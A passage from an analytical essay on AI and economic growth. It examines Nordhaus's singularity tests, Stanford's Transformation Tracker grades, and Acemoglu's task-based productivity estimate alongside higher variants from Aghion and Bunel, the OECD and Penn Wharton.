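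Wages also rise in the simulation, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because total income grows faster than that share falls. Wages grow 80% as fast as output (output growth divided by the elasticity), and by year 80 they are rising by 200% a year.

This happy result requires labour to be a single input that capital can't fully replace. Nordhaus also considers unskilled workers whom information capital replaces perfectly. Their wages fall with the price of computers. Wages fell in the same way for the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, whom firms prized for adding columns of figures quickly until calculating machines arrived. In Davidson's hypothetical, where robots can do any job, everyone would be in that position.

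### Six tests on US data

The model predicts that several quantities should be moving in particular directions as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus turns these predictions into six tests.

| What should be happening | US evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Estimates run from about 0.5 to 1.3 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
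| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive, but over a century away |
| Statisticians are missing rapid gains from information technology | No general speed-up in other industries, 1987–2014 | Negative |

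The first test matters most, because the model produces a singularity only if the elasticity is above one. Earlier studies disagree on whether it is. Ernst Berndt found values around 1.2 in 1976, and Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found about 1.25 in 2014. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, also in 2014, estimated 0.7 for US manufacturing, and Robert Chirinko concluded in a 2008 survey of the literature that the weight of the evidence favored a value below one.

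Nordhaus then estimated the elasticity of substitution himself, using data for US business from 1948 to 2014. He gets 1.08 if he assumes that technical change favours neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them steadily over time. When he corrects for errors that persist from year to year, the estimates become 1.12 and 0.75, and neither is clearly different from one. He concludes that the data provide weak evidence, if any.

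That verdict is arguably generous to the singularity hypothesis. In the singularity model, all technical change favours capital at a constant rate, so the relevant estimates are those that allow for such a steady bias. All of these are below one in every period he examines. The higher estimates assume a kind of technical change that the model rules out.

The evidence on information capital is more favorable to a singularity when measured over the full period. From 1929 to 2015, Nordhaus calculates an elasticity of about 1.6 for information-processing equipment and 3.5 for intellectual property. But the figure for equipment fell from 4.6 in 1948–65 to 1.7, then 1.0, and then 0.7 in 2000–15. These calculations also compare each type of capital with capital as a whole, so they indicate how readily firms replace other equipment with computers, not how readily they replace people.

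The productivity test gives the clearest result. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by decade follows an upside-down U, rising from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and then, in Nordhaus's words, slowing "to a crawl since 1970". Because productivity growth can rise for many reasons, passing the test would have been only weak evidence for a singularity, but failing it is stronger evidence against one, at least for the years the data cover.

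Capital's share of income has risen, so it passes Nordhaus's test, but with qualifications. He counts all income other than employees' pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and self-employment earnings, which are partly payment for work. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or to measurement problems, so he treats his figures as an upper bound. He also says economists don't understand the causes of the rise well enough to connect it with information technology.

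In the other test with a positive result, Nordhaus applies the 80% yardstick to information capital's share of the total capital stock. The simulation produced that yardstick for capital's share of income, so the estimate of "more than a century" is only rough. Most of the growth came from intellectual property, while the share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell in the most recent period.

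The mismeasurement test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of the value coming out of Silicon Valley. If statisticians underestimate how quickly computers and software improve, an airline that buys them will seem to get more output from the same inputs, and its measured productivity will jump. Nordhaus therefore looked for rapid productivity growth in industries that use information technology but don't make it. Productivity in the computer and electronics industry grew about 8% a year from 1987 to 2014, but there was no general acceleration in other industries.

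This method can't detect missed productivity gains in the information technology that consumers buy directly, which made up 23% of purchases of information technology in 2002. Nordhaus assumes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth there by 10% a year, which he regards as an upper bound. These purchases are about 2.5% of GDP, so the error in aggregate productivity growth would be 0.25 percentage points a year, though the draft mistakenly gives 0.025. An error of that size isn't trivial next to TFP growth of 1.0%, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

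### The date depends on the shape of the curve

The claim that a singularity is a century away comes from extending past trends in a straight line. Nordhaus projects that the capital share, rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, will reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. This implies a share of around 40% in 2015. His summary table gives a slightly later date of 100 years away, give or take 20.

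New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, but assuming one here instead of a straight line makes little difference to the date. A standard logistic curve that starts at 40% and initially rises by 0.47 points a year reaches 80% in about 2107, which is later than the straight line. The curve is steepest at 50%, so a share that starts at 40% speeds up only slightly before its growth begins to slow. An S-curve gives an earlier date only if the share starts near the bottom or if something steepens the curve itself.

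In the singularity model, something does. Faster growth pays for more capital, which raises capital's share, which raises growth again. To see how much this matters, take the model with an elasticity of 1.25 and constant labour, and start it from a capital share of 40% that is rising by 0.47 points a year. Let 5% of capital wear out each year and let the capital stock grow by 2% a year to begin with. For the share to rise at the observed speed, capital's productivity then has to improve by 7.8% a year. The model produces the following path:

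| Year | Capital share | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40% | 3.9% |
| 2035 | 51% | 6.4% |
| 2055 | 65% | 11% |
| 2065 | 73% | 15% |
| 2075 | 80% | 20% |

The theory that the trend is supposed to test puts the threshold about 25 years earlier than a straight-line extension of the trend does. Starting with capital growth of 1% or 3% instead of 2% changes the theory's date by only a few years.

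However, the first row of the table shows that the theory doesn't fit the facts. If the US capital share had been rising for the reason described in the model, output per worker would already have been growing by almost 4% a year, about twice the post-war average for productivity. An elasticity of around 2 would remove the discrepancy, but that is well above every aggregate estimate Nordhaus cites. The more natural explanation is that something else pushed up the capital share, in which case neither 2075 nor 2100 is much use as a forecast.

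The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view in *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the working paper. He notes that the data contradict four of the model's six predictions, and that the other two suggest a singularity is at least a century away. He also takes the best estimates of the elasticity to be below one, a firmer reading than the 2017 draft's "ambiguous". But he says this is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better. On this reading, the tests are strong evidence against one route to explosive growth and much weaker evidence against others.

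### What the tests could miss

In the model, rising growth gives a long warning of an approaching singularity. On the path in the table, output is growing by 11% a year two decades before it reaches the threshold. This long warning depends on the assumptions that capital improves at a constant rate and that its ability to replace labour never changes.

The EA-origin models are mostly about what happens if machines become able to do a whole job unaided. Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution from decades in which firms bought lathes, lorries and spreadsheets, none of which could do this, so their estimates may be of little use for machines that can. The US economy could have failed all six of Nordhaus's tests the day before Google's announcement in Davidson's example.

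Nordhaus recognises that a singularity would be a break with the past. He observes that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot rather than two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would rise without much acceleration. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably accelerate greatly if the first prediction came true. The energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Nordhaus believes similar savings could in principle stop scarce resources from holding back growth, so he does not rely on physical limits in his argument.

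Nordhaus largely agrees with Davidson about what would happen if machines could replace people throughout the economy, but they disagree about how likely that is and what evidence bears on it. Nordhaus writes that a singularity would require AI to take over all human activities, including laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children. He thinks nobody can settle in advance whether it will, so he looks at the data so far. Cotra and Davidson look at computing power and surveys of AI researchers, which could change a great deal before the results of any of the six tests did.

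A small sector that is growing very fast could also go unnoticed in national statistics. If an AI sector made up 0.5% of GDP and doubled its output every year at steady prices, it would add about half a percentage point to growth in the first year, one point in the second, two in the third and four in the fourth. Its effect would go from barely noticeable to unmistakable in about three years, too quickly for trends measured over decades to give useful warning.

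But if its prices halve each year as its output doubles, the sector stays at 0.5% of spending and adds the same half point to growth every year. Computing was much closer to this second case for seventy years. Nordhaus therefore insists on weighting growth by economic value, and argues that the key test is whether the quantity of information inputs rises faster than their price falls. Data on AI companies' revenue would therefore be a better early sign than data on their computation.

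The choice of period also affects the conclusion. Most of the tests use US data from after the Second World War, and productivity growth was slow for much of that time. If slow and fast periods tend to persist, this is a reason to push back the expected date of any acceleration by a few decades, but not to rule one out, since growth has risen before. The tests don't produce a probability. The estimate of "about 2100, plus or minus 20 years" is the date when a trend line crosses a threshold, and the range reflects how that date varies with the years used to fit the line, not the possibility that the trend changes. Someone who relied entirely on the tests could therefore still give a singularity before 2100 a substantial chance.

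### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus hoped his tests would let economists keep a "running scoreboard". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, now called the Transformation Tracker, is such a scoreboard. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, is on the team behind it.

The tracker keeps three of the original tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the elasticity between capital and labour because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops unmeasured productivity growth because regularly updated figures are lacking. The lab plans to add an indicator based on its own attempt to measure benefits that GDP leaves out.

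The third omission, the ratio of capital to output, is a matter of theory. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab agrees that it might at first, if firms install a lot of new capital before automation raises output much. Eventually, though, the ratio would fall as each unit of capital produced more. Nordhaus's own equation supports this, because once Y = c × A × K, the ratio K/Y equals 1/(c × A), which shrinks as A grows. The ratio would avoid this fall only if statisticians counted every improvement in a machine as additional capital. The slow fall in the US ratio since 1960, which he scored as a negative result, is therefore weak evidence either way.

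The tracker replaces the discarded tests with several new indicators. Growth in output and output per hour worked should rise almost by definition. Real interest rates should rise for the reason Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give. Energy use and electricity generation should grow faster because building and running so many machines takes power.

The most unusual addition is the "network-adjusted private capital share". It traces a dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain to find how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. At 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and the machines that make the parts, with no paid labour at any stage. The share is close to a direct measurement of the loop in Davidson's argument, in which robots build more robots.

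#### How the grading works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades each of the twelve indicators by the same procedure:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the series tends to wander from its trend.
2. It takes the level of the trend line in 2010 and simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, all of them centred on that 2010 level.
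3. It compares the average of the past year's actual data with the range of simulated values.
4. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

The update of 1 July 2026 gave these grades:

| Grade | Indicators |
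|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private non-residential fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector; primary energy consumption |
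| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Still, six of the twelve indicators fall in the mild or strong categories, which is somewhat more than chance would produce. If every series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, the rule would put between two and three there on average. But three of the six measure information capital in slightly different ways, so a single investment boom could move all three together.

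The choice of 2010 as the baseline also makes a large difference. A share that was already rising before 2019 and has kept rising at the same speed would look normal against its extended trend, but exceptional against the flat 2010 level. Both indicators graded as "strong evidence" fit this description, so their grades reflect the continuation of a trend older than modern AI. The tracker's note on each reads "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement".

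The lab chose the rule because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence in itself. That makes sense under the Nordhaus model, where a singularity begins as decades of steady increase in the capital share. But a comparison with the extended trend would be more informative about whether recent AI systems have changed anything.

Grades near a boundary can also change quickly. Real interest rates were graded neutral in an earlier edition, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called the Takeoff Tracker. By July the grade was mild, even though the accompanying note was still that rates were elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. The other eleven grades did not change.

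The tracker's results look much like those of the 2017 draft. Capital's share of income and the share of information capital are still rising, and they remain the measures closest to suggesting a singularity. Productivity growth still does not confirm one. The July notes report that neither TFP nor output per hour has broken from recent levels, and that output growth is near its historical average. One good year for productivity would not necessarily change these grades, because that year's average would have to exceed at least 80% of the simulated values, and annual productivity growth varies a lot even in ordinary times.

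The network-adjusted shares give the least support to predictions of explosive growth soon. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any sector is below the peak it reached earlier this century. If machines were beginning to build more machines with less and less human help, electronics should be one of the first sectors to show it.

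## Acemoglu's task-based estimate and its variants

Unlike Nordhaus, who started from national statistics, Acemoglu starts with experiments on single tasks, such as writing a press release or answering a customer's complaint, and works out what the savings would add up to across the economy. He was responding to much larger forecasts. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute had suggested that AI and other automation could add as much as 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies.

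Other economists have since put their own inputs into his formula, and some of their results are more than ten times as large as his. Haskel and Corrado call the shared method "task accounting". The equation hardly changes between studies, so the spread of results shows how much the choice of inputs alone can change the estimate.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for 2% of GDP and firms find a way to do it for 10% less. TFP then rises by 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. With many tasks, the gains add up:

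TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving in that task)

Averaging the saving over the tasks that AI affects gives the version Acemoglu uses:

TFP gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving

A cheaper task also changes prices, and firms respond by moving workers and machines. The formula leaves out these effects, which are negligible as long as the original improvement is small. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines where they earn the most, so moving a few of them gains almost nothing.

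Acemoglu's estimate therefore doesn't depend on substitution between tasks, which decided the result in Nordhaus's model. In the earlier example, where AI improves a third of all tasks, making those tasks 10% more productive raises output by 3.3% when the elasticity between tasks is 2, and by 3.2% when it is ⅔. When the improvement was hundredfold, output at the higher elasticity was about eight times output at the lower one. Acemoglu's full model has an elasticity between tasks, which he sets at about 0.5, but he needs it only for wages and investment.

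The theorem is reliable for cost savings of the size Acemoglu considers, but not for an economy in which machines do nearly everything. It also assumes that doubling every input only doubles output, so it leaves out the extra gain that Davidson's argument attributes to ideas.

### The ten-year figure, factor by factor

Acemoglu first estimates the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect. In a study published in 2024, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu uses a version of the ratings that allows for possible future software built on top of language models. He counts a task as exposed only if its rating is above 50%, and weights occupations by their total pay. The result is 20% of labour income, which he takes to be the exposed share of GDP too.

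Only some exposed tasks are worth automating. Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) compared the costs and benefits of automating tasks with computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of the tasks the software could perform. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks because he has no equivalent for other kinds of AI, and he acknowledges that this step is open to question. Multiplying the exposed share by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP.

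Acemoglu puts the saving on labour at 27%, the average of two experiments from 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang set professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer service staff an AI assistant, and found that the staff resolved problems about 14% faster. Acemoglu leaves a third experiment, by Sida Peng and colleagues, out of his main estimate. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, completed a JavaScript task 55.8% faster, but he thinks the task suited the tool too well to represent other work.

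The fourth factor is labour's share of costs, since saving 27% on labour saves less than 27% overall. In the industries with exposed tasks labour accounts for 53.5% of costs, according to US national accounts for 2018–22, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying everything gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP would thus be 0.66% higher after ten years than without AI, which amounts to about 0.064 percentage points of extra growth a year. In 2000–14, a slow period for US productivity by Nordhaus's figures, productivity grew by 0.66% about every eight months.

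Acemoglu also tries more generous inputs. Including the programming experiment raises the total to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, automation might be cost-effective in 30% of exposed tasks, and the total would be about 0.9%. He says that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the result much, and the later variants support this.

### Hard tasks, and the step from productivity to GDP

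The experiments all tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn. Acemoglu calls a task easy if people can reliably observe whether it succeeded and a simple rule connects the action to the outcome. Boiling an egg and confirming the identity of someone who has forgotten a password are both easy by this definition. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the causes interact and there is no large record of which diagnoses were right. An AI system would have to learn from what doctors usually do, so he expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor and to save little.

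To separate the two kinds, Acemoglu and a research assistant classified the verbs in the task descriptions by hand ("transcribe" is easy, "diagnose" is hard), along with 332 broader work activities. They also labelled 500 tasks individually and trained an algorithm on all this to sort the 4,089 exposed tasks. It put 72.6% of them, weighted by pay, in the easy group. Nobody had measured savings on hard tasks, so he assumes 7% of labour costs, half the customer service figure. The total becomes

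(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) = 0.0053

or 0.53%, which he considers more reasonable than 0.66%. The 7% is a guess, but it can't do much harm. With no saving at all on hard tasks the total would be 0.48%, and with the full 27% it would return to 0.66%.

Acemoglu converts the TFP gain into a GDP gain by adding the effect of extra investment. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by one minus the capital share. With a capital share of 0.43, the figure for US private business, GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the range is 1.4% to 1.56%. Acemoglu warns against reading the higher range as a larger benefit, since the extra investment uses output that people could have consumed.

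### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu describes several ways in which AI could raise output, and his productivity figure includes two of them.

| Channel | In the 0.66%? | Acemoglu's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks from people | Yes | – |
| AI makes people better at tasks they keep | Yes | – |
| AI improves tasks that machines already do | No | Generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation |
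| AI creates new tasks and products | No | Hard to measure, and the industry has other priorities |
| Firms add capital | Only in the GDP figures | It raises output without raising TFP |
| AI speeds up science | No | Large advances seem unlikely within ten years |

He calls 0.66% an upper bound because he also ignores slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise, both of which would lower it. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to change slowly. Firms also have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, and one study of digital technology predicts that this will take at least 20 years. The figure is an upper bound only for the first two channels in the table, since the omitted channels could push AI's total effect above it.

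Acemoglu omits new tasks partly because of his view of the AI industry. He thinks companies concentrate on automation and on making money from personal data. AI could bring much larger gains, he thinks, if they built tools that gave electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information, but he doesn't expect this without a fundamental change of direction. Someone with a higher opinion of the industry could accept all his equations and still expect a larger total gain.

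Some new tasks could also make people worse off. Acemoglu illustrates this with a study of social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). College students in the study would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but $19 a month for everyone they knew, themselves included, to stop. He applies the ratio of the second amount to the first to activities worth 2% of GDP, mainly social media, digital advertising and computer security. By this calculation, similar new activities could raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by 0.72%. He calls the calculation very speculative and doesn't subtract the welfare loss from his productivity estimate.

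Acemoglu's full model contains the same loop as Davidson's, in which output buys machines that produce more output. He notes that the loop could make output infinite and adds a condition that keeps it finite. In his conclusion, he says that he can't completely rule out a singularity, but that Nordhaus found no evidence of one. The model is also static. It compares the economy before and after a given change, so one year's gains can't speed up the next year's.

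### Tabarrok's critique

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok accepts multiplying these factors as a good starting point. He objects mainly to the estimate's scope. Acemoglu's title refers to the macroeconomics of AI, but the estimate covers little more than savings on tasks that AI newly takes over, and Tabarrok thinks it omits the most important channels.

Tabarrok begins with the growth that comes from machines getting better at work they already do. Electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved machines in this way during the second industrial revolution, when US growth was at its fastest. Acemoglu sets this source of growth aside in a single sentence about generative AI, although he applies his estimate to AI of every kind. Tabarrok points out that the technology behind chatbots also helps to train robots, drive cars and detect card fraud.

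Evidence from Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, strengthens this objection. They argue that firms typically automate a task when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in their historical data. Acemoglu counts a saving at the switch but no improvement after it. His argument that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier machines doesn't answer this objection, because tasks that AI takes over early in the decade could keep getting cheaper for the rest of it.

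By a rough calculation, this effect could produce an extra gain of about 0.6%, nearly as large as Acemoglu's whole estimate. The labour in his affected tasks is worth about 2.5% of GDP, and the calculation assumes that AI does all of that work and improves 5 percentage points a year faster than people for an average of five years. The first assumption is generous, so the true addition could be much smaller. Even doubled, his estimate would be far below most of the forecasts he was answering.

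Tabarrok complains that Acemoglu puts numbers only on harmful new tasks, despite having argued in earlier work that new tasks are a major source of growth. The complaint is partly fair. The published article gives reasons for leaving out beneficial new tasks, including the judgement about the industry's priorities, and the 0.66% estimate includes neither kind. But the difficulty of measuring the contribution of beneficial tasks is a reason to leave its size open, and in practice readers of the headline figure will take it to be zero.

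Tabarrok expects the largest effects to come through science, because of the feedback loop in research. He thinks even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth. Acemoglu again addresses the point in one sentence, saying that such large advances seem unlikely within ten years. Even if that is right for the decade he studies, it could be badly wrong for the following two. Davidson asked about growth by 2100, so he and Acemoglu disagree less about science than their numbers suggest.

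Tabarrok's last objection is that Acemoglu treats the technology of 2023 as if it would stay the same until the 2030s. He says few estimates made in 2018 would have listed graphic design and creative writing among the exposed occupations, but a few years later they were near the top. The exposure ratings allow for some future software, but the savings and the 23% are based on particular systems at particular prices. Tabarrok is confident that the prediction of small effects will prove wrong before the decade ends.

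The 2025 version in *Economic Policy* keeps the same omissions and almost the same result. When The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) asked whether AI could make workplaces more innovative and efficient, Acemoglu replied that he would be impressed if AI tools could automate 40% of a typical worker's tasks. He estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks in ten years. If it affected 40% at the cost saving he uses, TFP would rise by nearly 6%.

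### The same formula with other inputs

Secondary accounts of this literature are unreliable. Apollo Academy's table for investors, *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), lists one variant at 0.2 to 0.4 points of productivity growth a year, but the original paper gives 0.68. Acemoglu's own estimate also appears in several forms. His April 2024 draft gave 0.71% instead of 0.66%, and Haskel and Corrado list 0.12 points a year because they report labour productivity, which rises more than TFP when firms invest.

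#### Aghion and Bunel

Philippe Aghion, one of the economists behind the weak-link models, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France published their variant in June 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep all four factors and change three of them substantially:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. (The labour share of 0.57 comes from Acemoglu's draft, and it accounts for the whole difference between his 0.71% and 0.66%.)

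The 60% exposure figure comes from an International Monetary Fund study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel recognise that this is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but expect the two to be similar. A task-based study for the International Labour Organization put exposure in advanced countries at only 18.5%, so rating abilities instead of tasks roughly triples the result.

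Acemoglu treats the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues as the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. Some critics read it as the share that was profitable at the prices of the time, and argue that using it for a whole decade assumes AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs. If costs fall by 22% a year, automation is profitable for about 50% of tasks after ten years, and if they halve every year, for about 80%.

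The 22% comes from a 2022 study of hardware prices by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the review of explosive growth with Ege Erdil. They did the study at Epoch AI, so one of the higher estimates by mainstream economists relies partly on an input from an EA-origin institute. Acemoglu knows the study but leaves it out of his baseline. He argues that cheaper chips don't make AI proportionally cheaper, because firms also need data and programmers. He considers even a 10% annual fall quite aggressive. The two sides use the same evidence and the same equation but disagree about how much AI will cost.

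Aghion and Bunel estimate the labour saving by averaging all three experiments. They get 40%, compared with Acemoglu's 36%, because they use a later figure from the customer service study. The effect in that study was 14% in the first month and settled at about 25% or more after three months, as the staff got used to the assistant.

Using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for each factor, they get a range of 0.07 (Acemoglu's result) to 1.24 percentage points a year. They call 0.68 a median estimate, but it comes from one chosen set of inputs, and they don't assign probabilities to the range.

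Aghion and Bunel also make a separate estimate by historical analogy. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, as electricity spread through factories. In the United States it rose from 1.4% in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, with computers and the internet. If AI had the same effect, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year based on the European case, or 0.8 based on the American one. This assumes that each technology caused the whole acceleration, and it considers only two technologies, both of which succeeded. Growth later fell back in both cases, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same after AI has spread. They add that AI could raise growth permanently by producing ideas, an effect they leave out of the estimate, and that a few dominant technology firms could hold growth down by keeping competitors out.

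#### The OECD

In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, apply the method industry by industry. They start from the same kind of evidence on workers' performance, then combine the gains using a model of how industries buy from each other, so slowly improving industries can hold down the total. The abstract gives 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. A later version raises the TFP range to 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract reproduced in a Japanese blog post, *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025).

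Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the work to seven countries. They use Eloundou's ratings, under which 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, computing and professional services are exposed to AI, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They project adoption under three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity, at the speed of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. They count only firms that use AI in their core business, which excludes those that only use it to draft an occasional email. On that measure, between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI by 2034.

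The estimated contribution to annual labour productivity growth is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in the United States and Britain, which have large financial and professional sectors, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The top of the American range is about what computers and the internet contributed during the 1990s boom.

Filippucci and colleagues take a 30% gain from the most precisely estimated experiments and apply it to all costs, whereas Acemoglu applies 27% to labour costs only. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. That makes sense for a laptop, which is idle when its user isn't working, but less for buildings and equipment that a company needs however fast its staff work. Applying the gain to all costs roughly doubles the result without assuming that AI is any more capable.

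#### The Penn Wharton Budget Model

Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that projects how policy affects the economy and the federal budget. His paper, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, keeps Acemoglu's 23% and assumes a similar labour saving of 25%, which rises to 40% over the coming decades. But it puts exposure at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, using the same ratings.

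Arnon's appendix traces the difference to one group of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and all of it. For convenience, they also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took the middle group to be tasks of which AI could do exactly half, and his rule excluded them. By the original definition, AI could do more than half of each. Arnon includes the group with a weight of 70%. Using the scores as weights instead gives him 38%, so the difference depends on whether the middle group is counted at all.

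If Arnon is right about the definition, Acemoglu's own threshold should have led him to a figure close to 40%, and his ten-year gain would have been about 1.3%. This is the clearest case in these papers of two economists differing because they read the same column of data differently, rather than because of their methods or priors.

Arnon also models the pace of adoption, using the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. In his projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, after which the effect fades. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. A permanent effect of just under 0.04 points a year remains, because the industries that gain most from AI were already growing faster and make up a growing share of the economy. He leaves out new products, changes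 in quality and any effect on innovation, much as Acemoglu does.

### Which input explains the spread

The table gives the estimates in common units. Figures with an asterisk come from calculations using the papers' own numbers. For the OECD rows, the calculations use the 2024 paper's ratio of about 1.5 between labour productivity and TFP, and ignore AI that firms already use.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Part adopted | Saving on all costs | Horizon | Total TFP gain | Points per year |
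|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 14% | 10 years | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, then rising | about 13%*, then rising | to 2035 | 1.5% | 0.15* |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, slow adoption | about 30%* | 30% | 30% | to 2034 | 2.7%* | 0.27* |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 23%* | 10 years | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, fast adoption | about 48%* | 60% | 30% | to 2034 | 8.7%* | 0.87* |

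Aghion and Bunel's total is 10.3 times Acemoglu's, and the ratio splits neatly into the four factors:

3 (exposure) × 2.17 (adoption) × 1.48 (labour saving) × 1.07 (labour share) = 10.3

Exposure is the largest source of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Substituting their exposure figure alone would raise Acemoglu's 0.66% to 2.0%, while substituting only their adoption figure would give 1.4% and only their labour saving 1.0%. Exposure and adoption together determine how much of the economy AI affects, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. On a proportional scale, these two inputs account for about four fifths of the gap. Arnon's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's almost entirely because of exposure. In the OECD's slow scenario, though, applying the saving to all costs contributes more than either exposure or adoption.

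Much of the variation in estimates of exposure comes from how they define it, including whether they count tasks or abilities and whether they include tasks that AI can do only partly. A broader definition should go with a lower average saving, because it includes work for which AI is less useful. Aghion and Bunel combine the broadest measure of exposure with savings from experiments on work that suited AI well. Acemoglu's point about hard tasks therefore applies more strongly to their estimate than to his own, and their 0.68 points a year looks high for the AI systems they were describing. Estimates of adoption depend more than estimates of exposure on beliefs about the future, such as how fast AI will get cheaper and which earlier technology it will resemble.

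All the variants share Acemoglu's structure, and their gains stop or shrink to almost nothing once AI has spread. An extra 0.87 percentage points of growth a year, the highest figure in the table, would be a major change for a rich economy, but growth would still be far below Davidson's 30%. The economists disagree tenfold about the inputs, yet their estimates are close together by the standards of the EA-origin models.

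### How old the inputs are

Most of these numbers describe AI as it was in 2023 or earlier. Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers in Peng's experiment used a version of Copilot built on GPT-3, so some of the savings come from systems older than GPT-4. The exposure ratings are based on what language models could do in 2023. The 23% figure is for computer vision, which isn't the technology most offices have adopted since.

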